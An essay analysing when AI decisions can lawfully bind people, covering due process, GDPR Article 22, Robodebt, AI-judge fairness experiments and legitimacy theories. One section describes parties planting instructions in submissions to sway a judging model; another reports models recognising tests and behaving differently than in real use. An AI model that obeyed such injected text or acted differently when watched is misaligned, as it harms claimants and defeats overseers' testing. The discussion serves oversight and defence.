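The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which does not necessarily require a human decision. To decide what process is required, courts consider what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce an error, how much the risk of error would fall with extra safeguards, and what burden those safeguards would place on the government. This rule generally does not apply to private lenders and employers, but other laws do, such as those on discrimination and credit.

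In State v. Loomis, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS risk scores, Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence. He argued that he could not check his score's accuracy because the developer kept the method secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected this argument because Loomis could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing a score must warn judges about its weaknesses.

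The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them. In 2017 a federal court held that this could violate due process and let the claim go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to verify.

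In both cases a company kept its formula secret, and people formally made the final decision. The main difference was how much the decision depended on the score. The judge in Loomis also had the defendant's criminal record and the facts of the offence to consider, whereas a Houston teacher could lose a job largely because of a score that nobody in the district could reproduce. This focus on the score's influence resembles the CJEU's test in SCHUFA, although the Houston court reached it by asking whether the teachers had a fair chance to defend themselves. The Houston ruling is a weaker precedent because it came from a trial-level court and the case settled before a final judgment.

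Newer American rules refer to human involvement more directly. A 2025 White House memorandum tells federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use "high-impact" AI. It is an instruction to agencies, so a later administration can withdraw it. California adopted binding rules in September 2025 for businesses above a certain size, which must comply from January 2027 when they automate significant decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing:

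| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are significant automated decisions allowed? | Only for a necessary contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Usually, except with sensitive data | Yes, after notice |
| What can the person ask for? | An explanation and a human review | Information and a human review | An explanation, and an opt-out or sometimes a human appeal instead |
| When does a person's involvement take a decision outside the rule? | When it is more than a formality | When it is "meaningful" | When the reviewer understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and can change the decision |

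California's definition is the most useful because it lists things a court can check. The European authorities' guidelines contain similar requirements, but guidelines do not bind courts.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

A European housing office might use software that proposes 1,000 refusals a week. The office would want to know whether its staff are doing enough to keep these decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

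One official signs all 1,000 refusals in four hours, about 14 seconds each, and sees only a name and the proposed result. The decisions are almost certainly still automated. The official's formal power to reject a refusal does not change this if they learn nothing that would justify using it. Like Uber in the Amsterdam case, the office could not show that its official contributed more than a signature.

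A second official reads 50 of the 1,000 files properly before the letters go out and corrects any mistakes. Article 22 protects each person separately, so only those 50 decisions have real human involvement. Choosing the 50 most doubtful files would probably catch more errors, but it wouldn't change the legal position of the other 950 applicants. Sampling is still useful for finding faults in the software, but the office would also need a law authorising the automated refusals and a human review for anyone who contests one.

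The third official reads each file, which will usually be enough if the official understands the software's proposal, has the relevant facts and can reject the proposal. Human effort alone is not enough. European law might well treat an Australian aged-care classification as solely automated, despite the human work that goes into it, because nobody can change the result before it is issued.

SCHUFA raises another problem for the third official. If an outside company supplies a risk score and the official refuses nearly everyone with a low one, the score may itself be an automated decision, even if the official reads carefully. This is less clear when the office calculates the score itself, because the CJEU was partly concerned that the agency and the lender could each avoid giving an explanation, and a single office cannot shift that responsibility to another body.

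The office should therefore keep evidence of what its officials do. A short note in each file of what the official checked would be better evidence than the share of proposals they reject, particularly if it records any fact that the software did not have, such as one in a letter from the applicant's doctor. If the software were right in all 1,000 cases, the first and third officials would send the same letters. Only the third official's would be lawful if no exception applied, and the notes might be the only way to prove it.

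## What would make people and institutions comply?

An AI system's output binds people only because a law, a contract or a company's rules give it legal effect, and because software, an agency or a court then carries it out. Many people also comply voluntarily, especially if they consider the procedure fair. In two experiments, Americans rated AI judges about half a point less fair than human judges on a seven-point scale, but a hearing and an understandable decision together raised ratings by about the same amount.

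### Statutes, contracts and company rules

A short provision can give a computer's decision legal force. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 Australian federal laws that let computers make decisions, mostly through the same two-part provision. The first part of section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the department, use computer programs for any decision the Secretary may make, and under the second part, the program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Someone who ignores the program's decision is therefore in the same legal position as someone who ignores the Secretary's.

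A computer's output might not count as a decision. In 2018 Australia's Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter in which the tax office agreed to accept about A$839,000 from a taxpayer called Pintarich. An officer had entered the details into a template without seeing the finished letter. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. The court held, by two to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision.

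Section 6A gives a program only the powers that the Secretary has. It was in force throughout Robodebt, but the scheme was still unlawful because averaging someone's income could not prove a debt, whether a person or a program did the calculation.

Jobberns and Guihot read these provisions as covering discretionary decisions, since the wording makes no exception for them. Critics of the 2026 disability law said they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed automated discretion. Both can be right, because general words can cover discretion without mentioning it. A court might still want clearer words before accepting that parliament intended this. Parliament seems to have given the question little thought, since most of the provisions passed with little or no debate, and section 6A was a small part of a 2001 bill on debt recovery that amended several laws.

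Private parties can agree by contract to be bound by an AI system's decisions. A car owner and an insurer, for example, could agree to accept a program's valuation of a damaged car. The agreement binds only the parties, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair term. Employment contracts bind staff to a company's internal rules, so the company can discipline a warehouse manager who ignores the shifts set by an AI system, but it cannot impose those rules on a customer who never accepted them.

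### Four ways to carry out a decision

Suppose an AI system rules against someone in a dispute over $5,000. The ruling could take effect in any of four ways, depending on the kind of dispute:

| Means | What happens | Who can stop it | Who has the money during a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped payment | The agency's software withholds the $5,000 | An official with access to the system, or a court | The agency |
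| Debt collection | The agency deducts the debt from later payments | An official, a tribunal or a court, even between deductions | The person, except for what the agency has already deducted |
| Arbitral award | The winner asks a court to confirm the award, then enforces it | The court | The loser |
| Smart contract | A program sends the deposit to the winner | Only someone whom the program allows to pause it | The winner |

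A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers share and no single owner controls. It can hold a deposit and pay the winner as soon as it receives the AI's ruling. If its programmers gave someone the power to pause payments, that person can stop payment on a faulty ruling. Otherwise a court can only order the winner to pay the money back, which is little help if the winner is anonymous. In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Users of the Ethereum blockchain recovered the money by changing the network's software, a step nobody would take for a $5,000 dispute.

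A stopped payment is much easier to reverse, because an official may be able to restart it in minutes. But the agency has no financial reason to hurry, and the person goes without the money until somebody acts. An arbitration award is the slowest to take effect, because the winner has to go to court first. That gives the loser time to object, and a US court might refuse to enforce an award that an AI made alone.

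Automatic debt collection can also change which debts an agency pursues. When the government introduced section 6A, it said that a program would deduct debts from people's benefits and that this would always be cost-effective because it was automated. An agency that pays staff to chase debts has a reason to drop small or doubtful ones. That reason disappears when collection costs almost nothing, so some people may lose this unintended protection.

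Delaying a decision's execution would replace some of that protection. If the agency waits 28 days before collecting a $5,000 debt, it loses about $19 in interest at 5% a year, whereas a wrong deduction could leave someone unable to pay the rent. A delay is less suitable if the person is likely to hide the money, or if the decision protects someone, as when a driver accused of assault is suspended.

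### Do people accept an AI judge?

Software can withhold money, but it cannot make someone attend court or stay away from a former partner, so those orders depend much more on people's willingness to obey. Research on procedural justice has found that people are more likely to accept a decision if they think the process that produced it was fair.

A procedure seems fairer when people have a chance to speak. They value that chance partly because they might change the outcome and partly because being heard shows that they count as members of the community. It can help even when their views have little influence, but not if they think the hearing is a sham. Giving reasons for a decision also helps, provided the reasons seem sincere and adequate.

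*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether this also applies to AI judges. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story in which John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. In a hearing before the algorithm, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

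The participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7:

| Change in the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Smith has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is understandable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness by 0.582, almost exactly offsetting the loss from using an AI judge. An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human who offered neither. A human who offered both would still seem fairer than either, because the experiments showed no clear sign that either feature helped one kind of judge more than the other. The result is most useful for decisions that people now receive without a hearing, such as many benefit refusals, and less useful for courts that already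 hold hearings and give reasons.

Participants were also asked what they thought of the judge. The researchers attributed 29% of the gap to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy, 27% to doubts about its thoroughness, 12% to a belief that it understood Smith's perspective less well, and only 2% to a belief that he had less chance to speak. This suggests that proof of accuracy could narrow the gap, but the analysis depends on assumptions that the researchers could not test. Participants also doubted the algorithm even though the stories described it as highly accurate, so publishing a low error rate might not persuade many people.

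The type of judge also had a fairly small effect on the ratings. In the second experiment, the type of judge and whether there was a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation between participants. In the first experiment, the story mattered more than the type of judge. When a human decided, the camera dispute scored about 3.6 and the manslaughter sentence about 5.0, a difference roughly three times the gap between human and algorithm. Participants may have thought Smith deserved his refund and rated the procedure partly by its result.

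Nobody in these experiments had to obey a decision. The participants rated a stranger's case, so a court cannot use a half-point gap to estimate how many more people would ignore its orders. The data were also collected before ChatGPT was released, and people who now use AI every day may react differently.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants saw the reviewed decisions as just as fair as those made by a human alone, even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the recommendation. Human review fully closed the gap in perceived fairness among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

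The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. In the hypothetical European housing office, the public might be as satisfied with the official who signs 1,000 refusals in four hours as with the one who reads every file. Public acceptance is therefore a poor test of whether a review works, and an agency that only wanted people to comply would have little reason to pay for careful review.

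### Who answers for a wrong decision?

A company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two rulings from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A US federal court allowed a claim that the supplier of an AI system for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent, so the supplier may be liable too.

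Someone who receives a wrong decision should not have to find out whether the agency or its supplier caused the error. The agency could compensate the person first and then recover the money from the supplier under their contract. The official who is legally responsible also needs the power to change the system, or they will be blamed for errors they cannot fix.

All of this depends on records. For each decision, the agency should keep the submissions, the exact model version, its instructions and settings, any documents it looked up, the output, and any changes a person made. An outsider should be able to rerun the case from this file. The agency also has to save the reasons it gave at the time, because a language model asked for them six months later would write new ones.

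Appeals should go to people who do not report to the manager whose budget depends on the system. Those people also need a way to deal with faults that affect more than one case. If 50 appeals succeed because the system misread the same kind of payslip, many people who never appealed have probably lost money the same way. With good records, the agency could search for their cases and reopen them.

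Someone outside the team that runs the system should be able to suspend it, because that team has the most to lose from admitting a fault. But suspending a whole system can do harm. Switching off all the software at Australia's disability agency, for example, would leave many participants and carers unpaid. It would be better to suspend only refusals and new debts and let approvals continue, even if some of the approvals were wrong.

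### An update can change the outcome

A model update can change individual decisions as well as policies, even if the law stays the same. Suppose the law allows a late claim if the person had a "good reason". A language model applies those words according to patterns it learned in training, and a retrained version may accept different reasons.

The agency tries the new version on 1,000 closed cases and finds that it accepts 600 excuses, the same number as before. But the new version might accept 40 excuses that the old one refused and refuse 40 that the old one accepted. The agency would notice those 80 changes only if it compared the results case by case. It should also run the old version twice, because some of the changes may be due to chance.

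When legislators change a rule, they usually set the date it takes effect and can specify which rule applies to pending cases. Updates to an AI system need similar treatment. Otherwise, two people who applied on the same day might have their claims decided by different versions because one file took longer to process. Reviewers also need access to the old version, since rerunning a case on the new one shows only what the new one would have decided. Suppliers retire old models, so the agency's contract should let it keep each version at least until the appeal deadlines have passed.

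Editing the model's instructions can change decisions as much as replacing the model. In a minute, a technician could add a sentence telling it to accept an excuse only if the applicant supplies a document, and many honest claims would then fail. A named official should have to approve such changes, and the agency should publish them unless there is a strong reason not to.

### Submissions written for the machine

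A language model judging a case should weigh a party's submission as evidence, but it sometimes follows instructions written in the submission. A party may therefore be tempted to write instructions to the model instead of arguing the case.

AI agents could make this more common. Kolt expects them to use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and warns that they could make legal doctrine malleable. An agent that handled thousands of similar disputes for one company could try many versions of an argument and keep the ones that won. In experiments, models already favour the more skilful advocate, but at least part of that skill is legal argument, whereas text found by trial and error might win for reasons unrelated to the law.

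People flatter and mislead human judges too, but a trick that works on a shared model works in every case until someone notices. Showing each submission to the other side would help, because an opponent has a reason to look for anything suspicious. Many benefit claims have no opponent, so the agency would need its own checks, such as having people read a random sample of successful claims. It could also limit how often anyone can ask for a test ruling, and treat attempts to manipulate the system as it treats forged evidence.

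### When a model recognises a test

An agency should test a system before giving its decisions legal force, but the results are weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

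AISI also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they have noticed. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening faster than they had expected.

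A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases in which recognition did change what the model did. It connected awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these results and rightly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. That estimate matters because a model that is more careful in tests than in use is dangerous, while one that is less careful in tests is only hard to assess.

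In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

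This evidence comes from agents in safety tests and may not apply equally to models that decide benefit claims. Ordinary rules-based software does not behave differently when it is tested. But an agency could easily trigger this behavior in a model by checking it on a batch of closed files with the names removed, because such a batch looks like a test. A model that treated the batch as a test of impartiality might give less weight to an applicant's background than it would in live claims.

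The agency would get better evidence by running the system on live cases while officials still made the decisions, because those are the kind of cases the system would later decide. The consultants who checked the trial data for Australia's aged-care tool suggested a similar period of parallel running. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has gaps.

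Checks also have to continue after launch. Suppose officials re-decide 500 randomly chosen cases each month, and one month they find 10 errors, or 2%. The true error rate is probably between about 1% and 3.6%. With a sample of that size, officials would miss a slight rise in errors but would almost certainly detect a jump to 6%.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a technical design that would handle several of these tasks. They developed it mainly for AI agents that act for companies and deal with other companies' agents, but their argument extends to automated government decisions. Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it the authority to act.

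Under AULA, an independent registry would link each AI system to at least one legally responsible person or organisation. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can also apply, would set the limits of the system's authority. When the system tried to act, a program would check the action against the instrument and the legislation and court rulings in force at that moment. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" that ends the system's authority.

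A benefits agency could use AULA to let its system stop payments of up to $500. If the system tried to stop a $5,000 payment, AULA would block the attempt and an official would have to decide. The registry would show which department was responsible, and withdrawing the system's authority would prevent it from stopping any more payments. The ability to withdraw authority is the most useful part of the design, because a fast system could make thousands of wrong decisions before a court heard the first challenge.

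However, an authorised decision can still be wrong. Australia's aged-care tool would probably pass the checks, since the Rules prescribe its method and a human delegate formally makes each decision. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of the harm automation does without adequate legal control. AULA would have stopped Robodebt only if the check had treated averaged income as insufficient proof of a debt, but the government running the scheme assumed it was sufficient.

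The check may also have to interpret the law because, unlike a $500 limit, a phrase like "good reason" requires judgement. AULA allows for both fixed clauses and clauses that depend on meaning. If a language model interpreted the second kind, the agency would need version control, protection against manipulation and a route of appeal for the checking system too.

A shared registry would create a new risk, because whoever controlled it might be able to halt many systems at once, by mistake or on purpose. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance, a formal threat analysis, the legal basis and empirical validation among their open questions. Yet they argue that no economy shared by people and autonomous machines can keep functioning without this kind of infrastructure. That claim is much too strong for an unvalidated design, especially since an agency could name a responsible official,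 record model versions and cap the size of automated decisions without a national registry.

A small trial would show whether AULA adds enough to justify its complexity. One agency could use AULA for low-value payments and insert some decisions that exceed the system's authority. The agency could then measure how many of those decisions the check blocked, how many proper payments it blocked, and how long a full suspension took.

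## Would accurate AI decisions be legitimate?

Accuracy is a strong reason to let an AI system bind people, but probably not enough on its own. Someone who loses a case also has an interest in getting an answer from a person responsible for the decision. Supporters of AI judges give that interest little weight compared with quicker and more equal decisions, while critics think a court's right to bind people depends partly on meeting it. A right to have a person decide the case again would answer much of the critics' objection, though mainly for the people who use it.

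A decision-maker is legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that others must follow. Legitimacy differs from public acceptance, because people may accept an unfair procedure or resent a fair one. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* distinguishes three views of what makes public decisions legitimate. Instrumentalists judge a decision only by its results. Proceduralists judge it by how it was made, for example whether the people affected could understand the process and take part. Danaher holds the third view, which counts both, because a pure instrumentalist might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts, and a pure proceduralist might have to approve of a respectful process that reliably produced bad results.

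If an AI system decides at least as well as the officials or judges it would replace, an instrumentalist has no reason to object to it. Under the other two views, its legitimacy is still debatable.

### Equal treatment and shorter queues

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms can remove "noise", meaning unwanted variation between decisions. In one study of randomly assigned US asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Sunstein's argument assumes that similar people should get similar results, that human judges often fail to provide them, and that an algorithm running the same code treats identical cases identically. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, accepts much of this but replies that a system can be consistently wrong. The last assumption also fails for some language models, which can answer the same hard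 question differently when asked again.

The other main argument for AI judges is that they could reduce delays. According to figures from 2019, the backlog was 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Without an AI judge, a worker who has waited years for unpaid wages may realistically never get a judgment. Governments could hire more judges, but Tasioulas notes that voters are less willing to pay for courts than for health or security. Long delays also weaken the proceduralist's case for human judges, since a hearing held a year after an eviction is of little use to the tenant.

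### Raz on authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authorities exist to serve the people they bind. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as paying what they owe. On Raz's account, an authority is normally legitimate if people would follow those reasons better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. The authority should base its directive on the same reasons, and the directive then replaces people's own assessment of them. Raz gives the example of an arbitrator, whose ruling would be pointless if each party obeyed it only when they agreed with it.

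This account does not obviously require the arbitrator to be human. Suppose two neighbours disagree about who should pay for a fallen fence, and each exaggerates the strength of their own case. If an AI system applies the law more accurately than either of them, both are more likely to pay what they owe by obeying the system. Its authority would be limited to what it does well. Being good at fence disputes would give it no authority over child custody, and it might have none over a taxpayer who understood tax law better than it did.

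Raz later added the condition that getting the right answer must be more important than deciding for oneself. A system that chose better spouses than people do would still have no authority to choose them. Most legal disputes meet this condition easily, because nobody is entitled to be the judge in their own case.

Another of Raz's conditions is harder for an AI to meet. He held that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is presented as, someone's view of how they ought to behave. A program that predicts how past judges would have ruled may have no view about what the parties ought to do. A supporter of AI decisions could answer that the state adopts the output as its own view, as happens when Australian law treats a program's decision as an official's. That answer works well if officials wrote the rules the program applies, but it is less convincing if the output depends on patterns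 in training data that no official has considered.

### Volokh's test: does the opinion persuade?

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should judge an AI by its output, not its process. He proposes a competition between an AI and, say, ten average human judges. Each writes opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He would test the AI's fact-finding with cases where the organisers already know the truth.

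Volokh argues that experts who are persuaded by a judicial opinion have concluded that its result is correct, so if an AI keeps persuading them, they have no good ground for calling it a bad judge. He compares letting the AI decide cases to a law firm promoting an associate. Partners check every draft at first, but once they trust the associate's work, they stop checking and let the associate decide. He accepts that US courts would need constitutional authority before they could give an AI this power.

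Volokh applies the same test to compassion. A machine may be unable to feel compassion, but a panel could still judge which opinions reach the most compassionate results. If the panel chose the AI's opinions, he thinks people who wanted compassionate judgments would be getting them.

The test's weak point is its assumption that a persuasive opinion is a correct one. In a close case, a skilful writer might persuade one panel that the tenant should win and another that the landlord should. The test would then be measuring writing skill, and language models already write very well. The organisers could check for this by having the AI write an opinion for each side and showing each opinion to a separate panel. They should also give both panels the full case file, because an opinion can persuade by leaving out a fact that counts against it.

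The test also depends on experts who can recognise a bad opinion, and there may be fewer of them once AI has taken over most legal work. Volokh sees this risk but expects that some scholars and activists would still know the law well enough to serve on the panel.

### Huq's right to a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines several grounds for a right to have a human make the decision and finds that none justifies it in general. Accuracy doesn't justify it, because people who review a machine's decisions may add more errors than they remove. Huq's example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm that was binding until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

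Huq also doubts that dignity requires a human judge. A benefit claimant may find it more humiliating to have a stranger rapidly judge their failings than to receive an impersonal decision from a computer. The hope of mercy can't support a right to a human judge either, because nobody is entitled to mercy. The chance to offer new information is a better reason for human involvement, but it doesn't apply when only a fixed list of facts counts under the law.

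Huq proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it rates as a 20% risk go on to reoffend. Huq's proposed right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes the right as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument more than a claim to a correct decision.

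That distinction is hard on people like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom Huq discusses. She was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq would mainly ask whether the system was flawed, since even a good system makes some mistakes. But if a well-calibrated system refused housing assistance to 10,000 people and was wrong about 2% of them, a court that looked only at the system could dismiss the claims of all 200 people who were wrongly refused.

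Huq is cautious about individual appeals because the wrong people may win them. Wealthy parents, for example, might be the most likely to contest their children's low grades, and might get correct grades changed. This is a good argument for auditing the whole system and helping poorer people appeal, but it doesn't justify leaving a known mistake uncorrected.

Huq also supports a narrower role for machines than Volokh does. He would use them for frequent decisions that have enough past data and a measurable outcome to predict, which excludes many trials. He would not use them for morally charged judgments. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents his idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

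### Danaher's "threat of algocracy"

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that algorithms threaten legitimacy, even if they produce better results.

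Danaher adapts this from the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Experts may know best but be unable to justify their power in terms that everyone else can understand and accept. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to do more than hear what it does. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they don't need to read the code. Trade secrets can prevent this scrutiny, as can machine learning that even the programmers cannot interpret. Modern software also consists of many interacting programs, so understanding one may not explain the result.

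One reply is that the first premise implies that most existing governments are illegitimate. Few people can explain the tax rules that apply to them, and many depend on accountants. Danaher admits this but regards it as a compromise that people should overcome if they can. He fears that algorithms will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

Whether the second premise is true depends on the technology. A published rules-based system can be easier to examine than an official's intuition. Language models can also answer a claimant's questions in ordinary words for as long as the claimant wants. Danaher considered giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain other algorithms, but thought people would probably defer to the assistant. That worry is still reasonable, because a clear explanation can be false and most people would have no way to tell.

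Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and may treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. The loss of understanding is a drawback to weigh against these gains. Danaher does not show whether it outweighs them, and he does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms.

### Tasioulas on judges who answer for their decisions

Tasioulas tests AI judges against the rule of law, the standard they should be best able to meet. He understands it narrowly, as the requirement that laws be clear, stable and public, and that officials apply them as announced. He thinks the main purpose of these requirements is to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and choose how to act. An AI might apply the law correctly without respecting that ability.

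Tasioulas borrows a comparison from Plato. One doctor prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. Another listens to the patient, explains the illness and asks for consent before treating it. Even if both cured the same number of people, he thinks patients would have reason to prefer the second.

Tasioulas thinks a legal decision needs an explanation that people can understand, that justifies the result in law, and that helped to cause the result. He cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies using snow in the background. Most of its answers may have been right, but they were not based on the animals. A legal AI could similarly favour the party with the better-known law firm, then write an opinion that cites only the contract.

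Volokh replies that human judges are not much better. People often don't know why they believed a witness, and afterwards offer reasons they hope will persuade. The war-crimes experiment supports him, because the judges never mentioned how much the defendant's character had swayed them. A gap between the reasons given for a decision and its actual causes is therefore a weak ground for preferring human judges in general, but still a good reason to test any particular system.

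Tasioulas has a better argument, which is about what he calls answerability. A human judge can commit to following the law, decide what it requires in a particular case, and take responsibility for that decision. A program cannot make such a commitment, even if it follows simple rules that anyone can inspect. The people who designed or chose the program are responsible for it, but Tasioulas thinks their responsibility is of a different kind. They answer to everyone for how the system works in general, whereas a judge answers to the losing party for the decision in their case.

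He also values reciprocity between judges and the people they judge. Both can understand the law and choose to be guided by it, and both usually belong to the community it governs. A judge who fines someone for speeding must also obey the speed limit, whereas an AI has no comparable stake in the rules it enforces.

One objection to Tasioulas's argument is that it compares AI with an ideal judge. An official who signs 1,000 refusals in an afternoon isn't meaningfully answerable to anybody. Tasioulas replies that a human decision-maker could at least be truly answerable, and that people can reasonably hope for this. That hope has some value in a half-day hearing but very little when an official barely looks at the file. His argument therefore supports giving judges enough time, but it is a poor reason to keep a human signature on decisions that nobody has considered. He accepts that large gains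 in accuracy or speed might outweigh the loss of answerability, depending on the kind of case.

### Would the law shrink to what a machine can apply?

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman worry about how AI judges would change the law over time. They distinguish codified justice, which values uniform and efficient application of rules, from equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion in unusual cases. AI is better suited to codified justice. As courts use it more, people may come to judge all courts by their speed and uniformity, and pay less attention to what those measures leave out.

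Critics of Australia's disability law described an imaginary benefit in which a savings limit replaced the test of being "at risk of poverty". If an agency did this, officials might after a few years think of poverty as having less than that amount, though nobody had voted for the change. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem if the agency measured accuracy against the savings limit. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the related point that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision.

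Language models weaken this argument, because they can apply vague phrases to unusual circumstances. Codification can also be an improvement, since a published limit lets people predict the result and protects them from an official's prejudices.

The worry that judges would lose their skills is harder to answer. People learn to judge partly by making decisions that count, and Tasioulas doubts that discussing hypothetical cases is an adequate substitute. If AI decided nearly every case, fewer people would be able to tell when it got the law wrong. Re and Solow-Niederman fear that an AI might go on applying old attitudes after society had changed. Volokh suggests choosing a new AI judge every three years or so to address this, but the people choosing would need the skills that were disappearing.

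### The duty to give reasons

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an argument that would rule out AI judges however accurate they were. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a judicial decision binding. In his view, a court's authority depends on a justification that is specific to the case, that a reviewer can check, and that a human judge has written and can defend. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply such a justification because they produce correlations. He concludes that AI may support a judge, but the human judge's reasoning must remain the legally effective act.

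The claim about correlations fits a risk score well. A score of 8 out of 10 describes how people with similar records behaved and gives the defendant nothing specific to answer. The claim fits language models less well, since they can give a specific reason that a reviewer can check, such as that an application fails because the claimant's March payslip is above the limit.

The argument then depends on requiring that a human wrote the reasons. That requirement needs its own defence, because otherwise it rules out AI judges by assumption. It also conflicts with ordinary legal practice. Juries usually give no reasons, and Volokh points out that judges often issue one-line rulings. Tasioulas's account of reciprocity could explain why juries are acceptable, since jurors are fellow citizens of the person on trial. But if so, the objection to AI judges is more about who decides than about whether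 they give reasons.

### Can an explanation replace a responsible person?

Suppose the claimant replies that the March payslip included holiday pay from January. A fixed explanation is no help, because somebody has to consider the reply. An AI could consider it and change its decision, but there would be no person who owes the claimant an answer and can be at fault for ignoring the reply.

People who think that having a human decide adds nothing to legitimacy should be indifferent between a human and an AI tribunal that make the same number of mistakes, as long as both listen and explain their decisions. Volokh accepts that conclusion, and Tasioulas rejects it. More evidence about accuracy could not settle their disagreement, because they disagree even when the two tribunals are equally accurate.

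The choice between a human tribunal and an AI is harder if the AI performs better. A human tribunal might decide 1,000 claims in 18 months and get 60 wrong, while an AI might decide the same claims in a week and get 40 wrong. Anyone who still prefers the human tribunal must think that having an answerable judge justifies 20 more wrong decisions and a long wait. The harm also falls unevenly, because everyone gets a responsible judge but the extra mistakes ruin only a few people's claims. A critic of AI judges should be able to explain to those people why keeping the human tribunal was fair to them.

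### Would consent or a human appeal be enough?

Consent answers part of the objection, at least when both sides choose an AI arbitrator after a dispute has started. Volokh sees arbitration as a place to test AI judges before the public has to accept them. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, then approve an AI that produced those results. This would be fairer than a clause in small print, although a consumer group's approval is not the same as each customer's consent.

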